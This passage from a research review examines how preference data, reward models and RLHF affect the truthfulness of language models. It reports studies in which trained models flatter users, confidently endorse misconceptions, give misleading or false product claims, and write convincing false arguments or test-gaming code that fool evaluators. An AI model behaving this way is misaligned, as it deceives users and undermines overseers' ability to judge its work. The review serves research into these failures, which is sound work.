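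The regression is weak for this purpose because it counts agreement whether or not the user is right, and a good assistant should agree when a user says something true. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge whether the user's claim was valid and rate how far each answer challenged or endorsed it on a seven-step scale. They applied this to three datasets of human choices. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. In Chatbot Arena, real users voted on answers to their own prompts. In Community Alignment, people from five countries chose among four answers, which the researchers split into pairs.

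| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this preference weak, and cite earlier work by Cheng and colleagues that found small but significant differences of the same kind in four datasets. "Weak" is a fair description. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in the first two datasets, a preference about as strong as Sharma and colleagues estimated. Strong optimisation could greatly amplify it.

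Whether a preference for agreement would harm accuracy depends on which claims it favors. Raters should prefer agreement with valid factual claims, and the margin for agreement there was about +14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and +4 in Community Alignment. On contested factual claims, it was +9.8, +7.8 and +1.1, respectively. On invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, it was +3.4 in HH-RLHF, +23.4 in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The preference was also stronger when users seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. As the stakes rose from low to high, the margin grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

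Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the results weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because they like agreement. But they warn that if most of the claims in a dataset are valid, raters can reward agreement for good reasons and the reward model can still learn to score agreement highly whether or not a claim is valid. To correct this, developers would have to add or reweight comparisons in which the user is wrong.

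Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters favour agreement most when they wrote the prompt themselves. The large margin for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena fits this conjecture, but the overall margins do not, since HH-RLHF has the largest. Neither comparison is a proper test, because the datasets differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the answers. Also, a language model labelled the moral claims as invalid. Its judgements of inappropriate agreement matched the human majority on 92% of 299 test cases, but people might dispute the standard itself.

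### Choosing between a correction and a convincing falsehood

Ordinary comparisons may contain few well-argued falsehoods. To see what happens when they do occur, Sharma and colleagues assembled 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that humans use only ten per cent of their brains. In each prompt, a user states one and asks for a comment. The researchers prepared three kinds of reply: a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive paragraph endorsing the misconception. To make the persuasive paragraph as convincing as possible, they instructed a model to deceive, generated 4,096 replies and kept the one that a preference model scored highest.

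The preference model used to train Claude 2, Anthropic's 2023 assistant, scored the persuasive falsehood above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. When the correction came with an explanation, the model usually scored it higher than the falsehood, but at the hardest of eight difficulty levels the falsehood still scored higher 45% of the time.

The 95% figure is easy to misread because a one-line denial gives the user almost no information, and a scorer that rewards explanation will mark it down even if it detects that the denial is correct. The 45% figure is better evidence because both replies give arguments, but it comes from a small group of questions. Some of the "misconceptions" in that group are debatable, such as the claim that we are in an epidemic of sleep loss, and Sharma and colleagues warn that a few statements in their list may be true. They also measured difficulty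 by the probability Claude 2 gave to each statement being true. Claude 2 was trained using this preference model, so the two may well make some of the same mistakes.

Five crowdworkers per misconception then compared the falsehood with the explained correction, without internet access. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so their mistakes are more likely to come from being persuaded by the falsehood, or already believing it, than from wanting to be agreed with.

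This is a severe test because it uses instructions to deceive. The results show what raters without search tools would face if a model became good at arguing for whatever the user believes. They don't estimate how often raters reward falsehoods in ordinary data.

### Disagreement between raters and within one rater

Raters disagree more about facts than about most other qualities. Hosking and colleagues collected five sets of marks for 200 pairs of answers and measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, the lowest of all the error types. Factual errors are harder to spot than refusals because raters must know the answer or look it up.

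Raters also seem to judge accuracy partly by their general impression of an answer. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that belonged to a different prompt but were no less true than the others. Workers marked these answers as containing more factual errors, even though the instructions told them to judge truth regardless of the request. A separate question about accuracy, which Coyne recommends, therefore gives a cleaner signal than an overall preference, but it is still not independent of the rater's general impression.

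Individual raters can also be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of nearly identical items that the same person had rated. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, 136 of 683 such pairs (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart. In PluriHarms, whose raters scored how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) did. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded request for the same thing.

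In 44 of the PRISM conflicts, the prompt and the answer were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, a term from survey research for answers that people give without holding any opinion. For example, one person rated the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed another 14 as preferences that people construct on the spot, from whichever consideration comes to mind first. These categories are their own reading of a small sample, which they chose because the ratings conflicted.

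In their theory, routine factual answers, like greetings, give people no basis for a preference. If two answers both give the right date for a battle, the rater must still pick one. The label then reflects a taste in wording, or no preference at all, but the reward model is trained on it like any other label.

In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the other half, and removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this gap may simply reflect the scale, because someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Harsh raters will therefore look reliable however good or bad their judgement is. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

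On factual tasks, filtering raters by consistency would keep those who hold a misconception, since they give the same wrong label every time. Consistency checks also miss raters who define "helpful" differently, for example as "informative" or "emotionally supportive", if each rater sticks to one definition.

### Reward models that contradict the labels

A reward model can add its own errors to those of the raters. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of a small open reward model (435 million parameters) from the OpenAssistant project, one trained on other preference data and one also trained on HH-RLHF. On the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF, the first version gave the higher score to the answer people had chosen 57% of the time, and the second 74%. The second version still favoured the rejected answer in 26% of pairs, which Revel and colleagues call alignment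 resistance. In 8% of all pairs, the first version agreed with the rater and the second did not, so the added training had made the model worse on those pairs.

Even a perfect reward model would contradict many individual labels, although the term suggests a fault in the model. If raters would split 74 to 26 on every pair, a model that always scored the majority's choice higher would contradict 26% of the labels. Other models of this dataset fail about as often. The regression by Sharma and colleagues got 28.7% of unseen choices wrong, and the preference model with 52 billion parameters, which is more than a hundred times larger than the one in *SEAL*, got about 28% wrong. If a hundredfold increase in size barely helps, much of the error probably comes from the labels. The comparison is rough, since Revel and colleagues tested their model on pairs it had trained on.

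They found other signs of noisy labels. GPT-4 Turbo, asked to judge each answer's helpfulness and harmlessness separately, had no preference in 73% of the pairs. When it had a preference, it agreed with the rater in 86% of the pairs where both versions of the reward model also did, but in only 34% of those where neither did. Two models with different training thus often agreed with each other against the human label. The rater may have made a mistake, or the models may share a bias that the rater did not have, and their agreement does not show which.

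The reward model was also sensitive to tone. Revel and colleagues had another language model reword a random 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning, and the reward model's agreement with the raters fell from 74% to 71%. Among the features they tracked, only positive or negative sentiment had a statistically significant effect. When rewording made the preferred answer less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to the wrong answer rose by 13%. The effect was small, but rewording that kept the meaning should not have affected the score.

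### Length, lists, jargon and vagueness

Some biases are hard to detect in ordinary comparisons because the features they favor often accompany real quality. Thorough answers are often long, for instance, so a reward model that rewards length will look accurate. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by creating pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Since both versions were rewritten, the side effects of rewriting should largely cancel out.

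They did this for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Each feature had 100 pairs, and three people judged every pair. The researchers compared the human majority's preferences with those of four open reward models and three commercial language models acting as judges. The models' preferences differed from the majority's in 39.4% of cases on average, where random choice would give 50%. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' preferences differed from the majority's more than half the time. With 100 pairs, each of these rates has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points. All four reward models learned from the same public collection of preference data, so they may share its quirks.

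The reward models picked the list-formatted version 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists too, and the models disagreed with them on only about 15% of these pairs. In a sample of the training data, raters chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none. A reward model that had learned exactly this preference would score lists slightly higher, and would therefore favour the list in every pair that differed in nothing else. The measure counts only which version scores higher, not by how much, so a high rate need not mean that the reward model exaggerates what people want.

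Averaged over the five features, the correlation between a feature and people's choices was −0.12, so people slightly disliked the exaggerated versions. For a reward model's choices, the correlation was +0.36. Fitting the raters' preferences accurately could make a mild liking more consistent, but it could not reverse a dislike. The reward model probably favored these features because they often accompany better answers in the training data.

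For factual tasks, vagueness may be the most damaging of the five. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters penalise vague statements less because such statements are harder to prove false. They tested vagueness mostly on human-written questions about language-processing research, where a useful answer has to be specific. A policy that optimised a reward with this bias could avoid errors by claiming almost nothing.

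Length bias has the opposite effect, because a longer answer usually makes more claims that could be wrong. In the counterfactual pairs, the models preferred the padded version 60.1% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues cite Singhal and colleagues, who in 2023 traced reward gains during RLHF to longer answers and found that length correlates with the preferred label in public datasets. Hosking and colleagues also found that human scores rose with length until repetition became a problem. The preference therefore begins with people, who may take length as a sign of thoroughness, and the reward model can apply it even when the extra words add nothing.

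Sycophancy here means flattery, which need not involve false claims. In the published example, the altered answer praises the user's question about exercise as insightful but says nothing false. People and reward models each chose the flattering version about half the time, while the commercial language-model judges chose it 75 to 85% of the time. On this evidence, replacing human raters with language models could make the training signal more favourable to flattery.

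Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the biases by training the reward models further on pairs in which the exaggerated version was labelled as worse. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average difference between the models' and people's rates of choosing the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, stayed about the same. The benchmark is therefore a poor measure of these biases, and a developer who chose a reward model by its overall ranking could easily pick a badly biased one.

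### From a biased scorer to a biased assistant

A biased reward model does not always produce a biased assistant. Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model. The more answers it chose from, the less likely the chosen one was to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. The same kind of error became more common when Anthropic trained Claude 2 by reinforcement learning that also used this preference model. The two procedures differed in starting model, prompts and optimisation method. The outcome depends on which answers the starting model gives as well as how the preference model scores them, as in the formula for agreement that Shapira and colleagues derived.

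When Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers before the conversation, the same preference model selected less sycophantic answers. The model therefore seems able to detect many of the falsehoods it normally rewards, which an audit that only records its normal scores would miss.

Sycophancy can also enter a model before the preference stage. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) after each stage of training. In one test, they asked the models mathematical and medical questions and then disputed the correct answers. The table shows the overall rate at which models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

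| Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |

All three models performed worst before any tuning, and preference training improved two of them. Across this test and two others, on opinions and personal advice, preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest increase was on the opinion test, where Tülu 3's sycophancy rose from 84.8% to 92.0%.

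Yang and colleagues also searched the training data for text that activates the models' internal representation of sycophancy. In every model family, the four datasets with the strongest activation were used for supervised fine-tuning. An audit of preference comparisons alone would have missed them. The researchers acknowledge that strong activation doesn't prove a dataset caused the behaviour. And if other assistants wrote some of the fine-tuning examples, the behaviour could still come indirectly from those assistants' own preference training.

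These models learned from comparisons through DPO or a related method, so the results may not hold for large assistants that developers optimise heavily against a separate reward model. Outsiders can't check, because the leading laboratories do not publish their preference data. Sharma and colleagues could test the preference model behind Claude 2 because nearly all of them worked at Anthropic. Most other audits use the same few public sources, and three of the audits described here rely on HH-RLHF, which dates from 2022. Public data are a poor guide to private data because preferences depend so much on who chooses and what they are asked to do. For invalid moral claims, for example, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a strong preference for agreement in one public dataset and a slight preference against it in another.

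## Training experiments: what optimising for approval does to accuracy

To see how optimisation affects accuracy, researchers have to train a model and test it before and after, because an audit can only show which answers a reward model scores highly.

### Over-optimisation

A reward model only estimates what raters would approve of, and a policy trained hard enough will find answers for which the estimate is too high. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied the resulting overoptimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising beyond some point while the true reward falls. Tracking this with human raters would take a very large number of labels, so they used a "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained a second reward model on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised answers against the second model and recorded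 both models' scores.

A short formula describes the gold score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the reference model. Under reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score is

R(d) = d(a − b log d),

where the constants a and b depend on the size of the learned reward model and on its training data. The derivative, a − b − b log d, is zero at d = exp(a/b − 1), so the gold score peaks there. The gain is back to zero at d = exp(a/b), which is e times as far from the start. In terms of the KL divergence itself, that is e², or about 7.4 times as far. If the gold score peaked at a divergence of 25, for example, the policy would be no better than the reference model at 185 and worse beyond that.

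The same rise and fall occurs in DPO and related methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) replaced the gold score with GPT-4's judgements of which answer was better, and found that the formula fitted them well. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the general shape is better established than the exact equation. It is also unclear how far extra data postpones the fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect.

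The gold score in these experiments represents approval, not accuracy. Over-optimisation of this kind produces answers that people dislike, so a developer can detect it by showing raters a sample of the answers. But if raters approve of false answers, their approval can keep rising while accuracy stays the same or falls, and this check will not reveal the problem.

### Human evaluators before and after RLHF

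Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models on an automatic reward that imitates how a person with limited time judges whether an output is correct. Before and after training, they measured whether outputs were correct and whether people with limited time judged them correct.

One task was reading comprehension on the QuALITY dataset. Each question concerned a passage of about 5,000 tokens and had two possible answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose an answer and argue for it. People who had read the passages without a time limit had determined the correct answers. The other task was programming on the APPS benchmark, where a program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, about 34 on average.

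For question answering, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 531 examples, then trained it with reinforcement learning using one of two rewards. The task-specific reward came from a model trained to imitate people's judgements of answers and arguments about passages like those in the task. The general reward came from a model trained on 38,716 Chatbot Arena comparisons.

The programming experiment had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so it used a crude rule based on how evaluators had behaved in a pilot study. They had tested each program with only 2.4 simple cases on average, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the human judgements, compared with 0.63 between one person's judgements and another's. Actual correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the human judgements.

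For the evaluation, 35 freelancers, all native English speakers, had three minutes to judge each answer and could refer to the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know which model had produced an output. In each setting, they judged outputs from both models on 250 questions.

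| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Question answering, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column is the false-positive rate, calculated only on questions that both models got wrong. Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. With the general reward, accuracy on the reading task fell from about 52% to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

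With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. After training, the arguments led them to approve more wrong answers and also to reject more right ones. If half of the answers were right both before and after training, the 6.0-point rise in approval and 15.6-point rise in errors imply that approval rose by about 22 points for wrong answers and fell by about 10 points for right ones.

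Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after the models were trained. They were not careless. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both models, and on the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained reading model gave more consistent arguments and more convincing evidence for its wrong answers, and some of that evidence was invented. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and more likely to pass the simple tests that people try.

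Wen and colleagues also trained models on an accurate reward, given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. People evaluated the outputs on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false-positive rate increased far less than with the imitation rewards. On the reading task, this reward did not encourage good explanations, so the arguments were often unconvincing and evaluators tended to answer that they were unsure. Wen and colleagues conclude that errors in the imitation reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, taught the models to exploit human weaknesses.

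### A failed replication

The reading experiment has a serious flaw. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to extend the work, and examined its code when their own trained models gave the same letter almost every time. The code cut each story off after a few hundred tokens before giving it to the language model. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from what was left. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the story.

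A reward model that cannot check an argument against the story can only score how plausible the argument sounds. If right and wrong answers sound equally plausible, the covariance condition that Shapira and colleagues derived for sycophancy implies that accuracy should not change, which is roughly what Wen and colleagues found. Their accurate-reward run couldn't have exposed the problem, because an answer key gives the right reward without the story.

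Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward and a newer model, Llama 3.1. They gave the whole story to both the language model and the reward model, and had the language model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the learned reward rose too. When they kept the new model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the whole story.

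In their corrected version, Chandna and colleagues changed the truncation, but they also told the reward model which quotations matched the story word for word and instructed it to give high scores only to correct answers with correct arguments. These additions are sensible, but they make the reward much closer to a fact check than a hurried person's approval would be. The team had the computing budget for only a few runs and did not test the task-specific reward. They also did not repeat the human evaluation, so we don't know whether people would have found the remaining wrong answers, 28% of the total, more convincing than before.

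For the run with shortened stories, they report that reward hacking disappeared, by which they mean that accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. But a model can still become more persuasive while its accuracy stays near chance, and only a human evaluation would detect that.

Chandna and colleagues made smaller checks on the programming task. The code for this task cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense code, which would partly explain why the programs became harder to read, but the researchers would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect.

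Wen and colleagues stand by their claim and defend their design in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They say that withholding the story from the reward model imitates real supervision, because people in a hurry cannot check a long document for every answer, and that many developers without the largest computing budgets also shorten inputs. Their first argument has some force, since most people need around a quarter of an hour to read a 5,000-token passage, and an evaluator with three minutes sees only part of it. But their paper did not mention these choices and presented its setup as standard practice. A rater who can search a passage for a quotation also has much more information than a reward model that never receives the passage.

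The human results still describe how people responded to these particular models. They show that training on a reward that ignores the truth can make wrong answers much harder to spot, but not that ordinary RLHF fails to improve accuracy. In the one corrected run, ordinary RLHF improved accuracy a great deal.

### False claims when the model has the facts

Wen and colleagues' model lacked the information it needed because the stories had been cut. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested models that had the relevant information. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of statements made without regard for their truth.

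In Liang and colleagues' main experiment, an assistant helps a customer choose between three products. The customer wants a particular feature but sees only the prices. The assistant also sees product details, which show that the cheapest product has the feature, show that it doesn't, or leave this unclear. Liang and colleagues built 1,200 scenarios of each kind and used a language model to classify what the assistant claimed. They compared Llama-3-8B with a version from earlier work that was trained with RLHF for immediate user satisfaction.

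| What the product details say | Claims the feature is present, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Preference training made the model less accurate in this setting. The share of answers that matched the product details fell from 71% to 44%, averaged over the three cases.

The effect on overall accuracy depends on how often products have the requested feature. If 90% had it and the rest were split evenly between the other two cases, the same percentages would mean that overall accuracy rose from 85% to 90%. A developer who tested the model on these products would see an improvement, even though it had become far worse at telling customers what they did not want to hear.

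To find out whether the model had lost track of the facts or had stopped reporting them, Liang and colleagues also asked it multiple-choice questions about the same features. They took the probability p that it gave to a statement being true as its internal belief, and compared this with its explicit claim y, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |corr(p, y)|.

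The index measures how little a model's claims depend on its beliefs. It is 0 if the claims follow the beliefs perfectly and 1 if the two are unrelated. A consistent liar would also score 0, because the lies would still depend on the beliefs. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF, while the beliefs stayed largely intact. Much of the knowledge was evidently still in the model, so a different prompt or reward might recover it. The index doesn't show why the claims came to depend less on the beliefs, because a model that learned to say "yes" to every customer would get a high score, and so would one that answered at random.

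These customers, like the reward models in the reading experiment, could not check the assistant's claims when they gave their approval. They could see only the price, so an enthusiastic false answer looked the same to them as a true one. After training, more than 80% of answers got the top satisfaction rating, a rise of 48% over the original model. Customers would presumably have given lower ratings if they had rated the assistant after the product arrived.

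Liang and colleagues also counted four kinds of misleading language. One was paltering, which means using literally true statements to create a false impression, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Paltering became 57.8% more frequent in the shopping scenarios, and the harm associated with each instance, measured by customers' eventual choices, nearly doubled. If this is right, checking whether each sentence is true would miss much of the harm.

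The labels for misleading language are much less reliable than the counts of false claims. Human judges hardly agreed on them, with a Krippendorff's α between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The language model that did the labelling matched the human majority in 70 to 90% of cases. The increase in misleading language was also far smaller in other settings. On 2,400 scenarios covering 100 kinds of assistant, the four kinds of misleading language rose by 7.9% to 9.9%, and on political questions they rose by 4.1% to 9.8%.

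### Calibration

A model that is sometimes wrong is less dangerous if users can tell from its confidence when to doubt it. Calibration can refer to the probabilities a model assigns to its answers or to the confidence it states in words, and preference training can damage each in a different way.

OpenAI reported in 2023 that the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to answers became less well calibrated during post-training. The result covered post-training as a whole, so it didn't isolate RLHF, but the solution of the KL objective shows how such a loss can occur. Suppose a well-calibrated reference model gives an answer a probability of 70% and is right on 70% of such questions. If the reward model scores that answer 0.5 points above the alternative, optimisation with β = 0.1 raises its probability to 99.7%. The answer is still right only 70% of the time. The new probability reflects the reward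 gap and the strength of optimisation, and has little to do with the chance of being right.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested how reward models respond to stated confidence by adding a line with a confidence score out of 10 to pairs of answers from RewardBench. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently preferred the high-confidence copy, whether the answer was good or bad. Datasets of human comparisons rarely contain explicit confidence scores, so the models had probably generalised from a preference for assured writing. Hosking and colleagues found that people's ratings also rise with perceived assertiveness.

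The effect on a trained policy was less consistent. Leng and colleagues grouped answers by stated confidence and measured expected calibration error, the average gap across groups between mean confidence and the share of correct answers. The table gives results, in percentage points, for Llama3-8B answering directly.

| Training | CommonsenseQA | TruthfulQA | Professional knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
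| Supervised fine-tuning only | 20.8 | 46.1 | 43.1 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 17.3 | 42.5 | 40.8 |
| RLHF that also asks for confidence | 22.2 | 54.8 | 49.5 |
| PPO-M | 12.1 | 39.9 | 38.5 |
| PPO-C | 4.6 | 34.9 | 33.2 |

Ordinary RLHF reduced Llama3-8B's calibration error in 9 of the 12 comparisons reported by Leng and colleagues, although they write that it worsened calibration. The comparisons covered six datasets, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The model was already very overconfident before RLHF. On TruthfulQA, its accuracy rose from 41% to 47%. If its confidence exceeded its accuracy in every group of answers, its average stated confidence rose less, from about 87% to 89%, so the gap narrowed. For Mistral-7B, the other model they trained, ordinary RLHF made little difference to calibration on the three datasets with the clearest comparison.

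The third row of the table is better evidence of harm from the reward. Ordinary RLHF prompts rarely included requests for a confidence score, so the reward model's preference for high scores had little effect. When Leng and colleagues added such requests to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts and left the reward model unchanged, average confidence on TruthfulQA rose to about 99%, by the same calculation. On CommonsenseQA, a randomly chosen correct answer had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only 51% of the time (counting ties as half), so the scores had become almost useless for distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones.

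They propose two corrections, both named after proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. PPO-M retrains the reward model on answers with high and low confidence scores attached. With y_w for the answer that raters chose and y_l for the one they rejected, it minimises

−E[log σ(r(y_w, high) − r(y_w, low)) + log σ(r(y_l, low) − r(y_l, high))].

This teaches the reward model to prefer high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the score during reinforcement learning. It removes the confidence line, scores the answer by itself to get r₀, and uses the reward

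r₀ + 2(r₀ − m)(c − ½),

where c is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 and m is a running average of recent scores. High confidence therefore earns a bonus on answers that score above average and a penalty on answers that score below it.

Both corrections reduced calibration error on the three datasets in the table, with little change in accuracy or in scores for general conversation. But both treat an answer as deserving confidence if raters preferred it or the reward model scores it highly, without checking it against the correct answer. If raters share a misconception, the model will learn to state it confidently.

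Another weakness of PPO-C is that an above-average score may reflect the prompt more than the answer, because Bradley–Terry scores have no common zero point across prompts. Results on TruthfulQA are consistent with this. PPO-C reduced the model's average confidence to about 79%, but its confidence became no better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. Correct answers had higher confidence than wrong ones only 49% of the time.

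### Warmth without RLHF

All of these experiments changed the model's style as well as its reward, so the change in style may have caused some of the errors. Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) provide a check in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, where they fine-tuned models on answers rewritten to sound warmer, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. The rewriting instructions required keeping every factual detail and roughly the same length. The fine-tuned models nevertheless made more errors and endorsed more false beliefs.

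Training on examples of a friendly manner can therefore reduce accuracy without any optimising for approval, even when every fact in the examples is unchanged. This fits the finding by Yang and colleagues that the training data most associated with sycophancy came from supervised fine-tuning. RLHF can still contribute, because raters who like warmth will push a model towards the same manner. But a rise in errors after RLHF doesn't by itself show that raters rewarded false answers, since they may have rewarded only a warm tone, which led to the errors.

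The rewriting instructions also asked for responses that acknowledge and validate the user's feelings. A model could easily extend that validation to the user's beliefs, so the experiment doesn't show whether a kind tone alone would do the same harm. Comparing warm rewrites that validate feelings with warm rewrites that don't would separate the effect of validation from that of tone.

### Small models and short evaluations

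The experiments by Wen, Leng and Liang and their colleagues measured the effects of RLHF on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The effects may differ in larger models, and it is hard to predict in which direction. A stronger model knows more, so it can more often earn the reward easily by giving the true answer, as Llama 3.1 seems to have done once it had the full story. But it can also argue better for a false answer when it doesn't know the true one. Nobody appears to have repeated the human evaluation by Wen and colleagues on a stronger model, which would be the most direct test.

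Evaluators had three minutes, which is short for a long passage but not unusual for feedback from the public. Wen and colleagues say such feedback often comes from untrained users who spend about a minute on a judgement. Their results are therefore more relevant to public votes than to judgements by specialists who look things up. The researchers did not vary the time limit or the evaluators' skill, so we can't tell how much the false-positive rate would fall if people had ten minutes or an hour.

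Most of these studies also trained on a single reward, whereas recent recipes use several. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published post-training recipe, has separate reinforcement learning stages for reasoning and code, and uses a learned reward only for open-ended quality, where no automatic check exists. It warns that a higher score from such a reward model does not always mean a better response. In a pipeline like this, there would be little reason to reward a program for passing only the two easiest tests, since the full set is available. But a question about history or health that a user asks mid-conversation usually has no automatic check, so it would fall to the stage that uses the learned reward.

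## Training experiments that replace or correct the approval signal

A program can often check the individual claims in an answer against a source, even when the question has no answer key. Researchers can therefore reward a model for true claims instead of human approval and test whether its accuracy improves, as it should if rewarding approval causes the errors.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

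Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, tried this on short biographies and answers to medical questions. Suppose a model writes that Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951, was born in Paris and plays the flute. GPT-3.5 splits the text into these three claims. A smaller model trained for fact-checking then compares each claim with Wikipedia, and the answer's score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. Only the birthplace is right, so this answer scores one third. This scoring method, FactScore, comes from earlier work by Min and colleagues.

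A second method needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as which instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays, and a language model answers it 20 times. A program groups the answers that mean the same thing, and the claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group. The text's score is the average of its claims' scores.

This second score measures how consistently the model answers a question, which is only a rough guide to truth. If 15 of the 20 answers name the cello, that claim scores 0.75 even when the biography said "flute". If a model has learned the myth about the Great Wall and repeats it in 18 of 20 answers, the myth scores 0.9.

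Tian and colleagues turned the scores into comparisons. For each of 296 people, they sampled ten biographies from the model and labelled the higher-scoring one in every pair as preferred. With 45 pairs per person, this produced up to 13,320 comparisons without any human labels. They trained the model on these with DPO and tested it on biographies of 59 other people. The medical experiment worked the same way, with 150 conditions for training and 50 for testing. The table gives the average number of correct and incorrect claims per answer for Llama-2-7B, with the share of correct claims in brackets.

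| Training | Biographies | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.2 / 5.2 (70%) | 11.8 / 6.8 (64%) |
| Llama-2-Chat, with RLHF | 19.0 / 6.4 (75%) | 9.6 / 5.5 (64%) |
| Comparisons scored with Wikipedia | 17.1 / 2.0 (90%) | 12.5 / 3.5 (78%) |
| Comparisons scored by consistency | 11.3 / 2.1 (85%) | 11.4 / 4.8 (70%) |

Training on the Wikipedia comparisons reduced the share of false claims by 58% on biographies and 40% on medical questions, relative to Llama-2-Chat. The fine-tuned model is the fairer baseline because it was also specialised in these two tasks, whereas Llama-2-Chat is a general assistant. The improvement over the fine-tuned model was at least as large. That model had no preference training, so approval can't have caused its errors. A reward for truth evidently also removes errors that have other causes, so its success doesn't show that approval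 caused the errors it removed.

The consistency score was less dependable. With the older Llama-1-7B, it raised the share of correct medical claims only from 63% to 64%, and the number of false claims per answer went up.

### Helpfulness and factuality in the same pipeline

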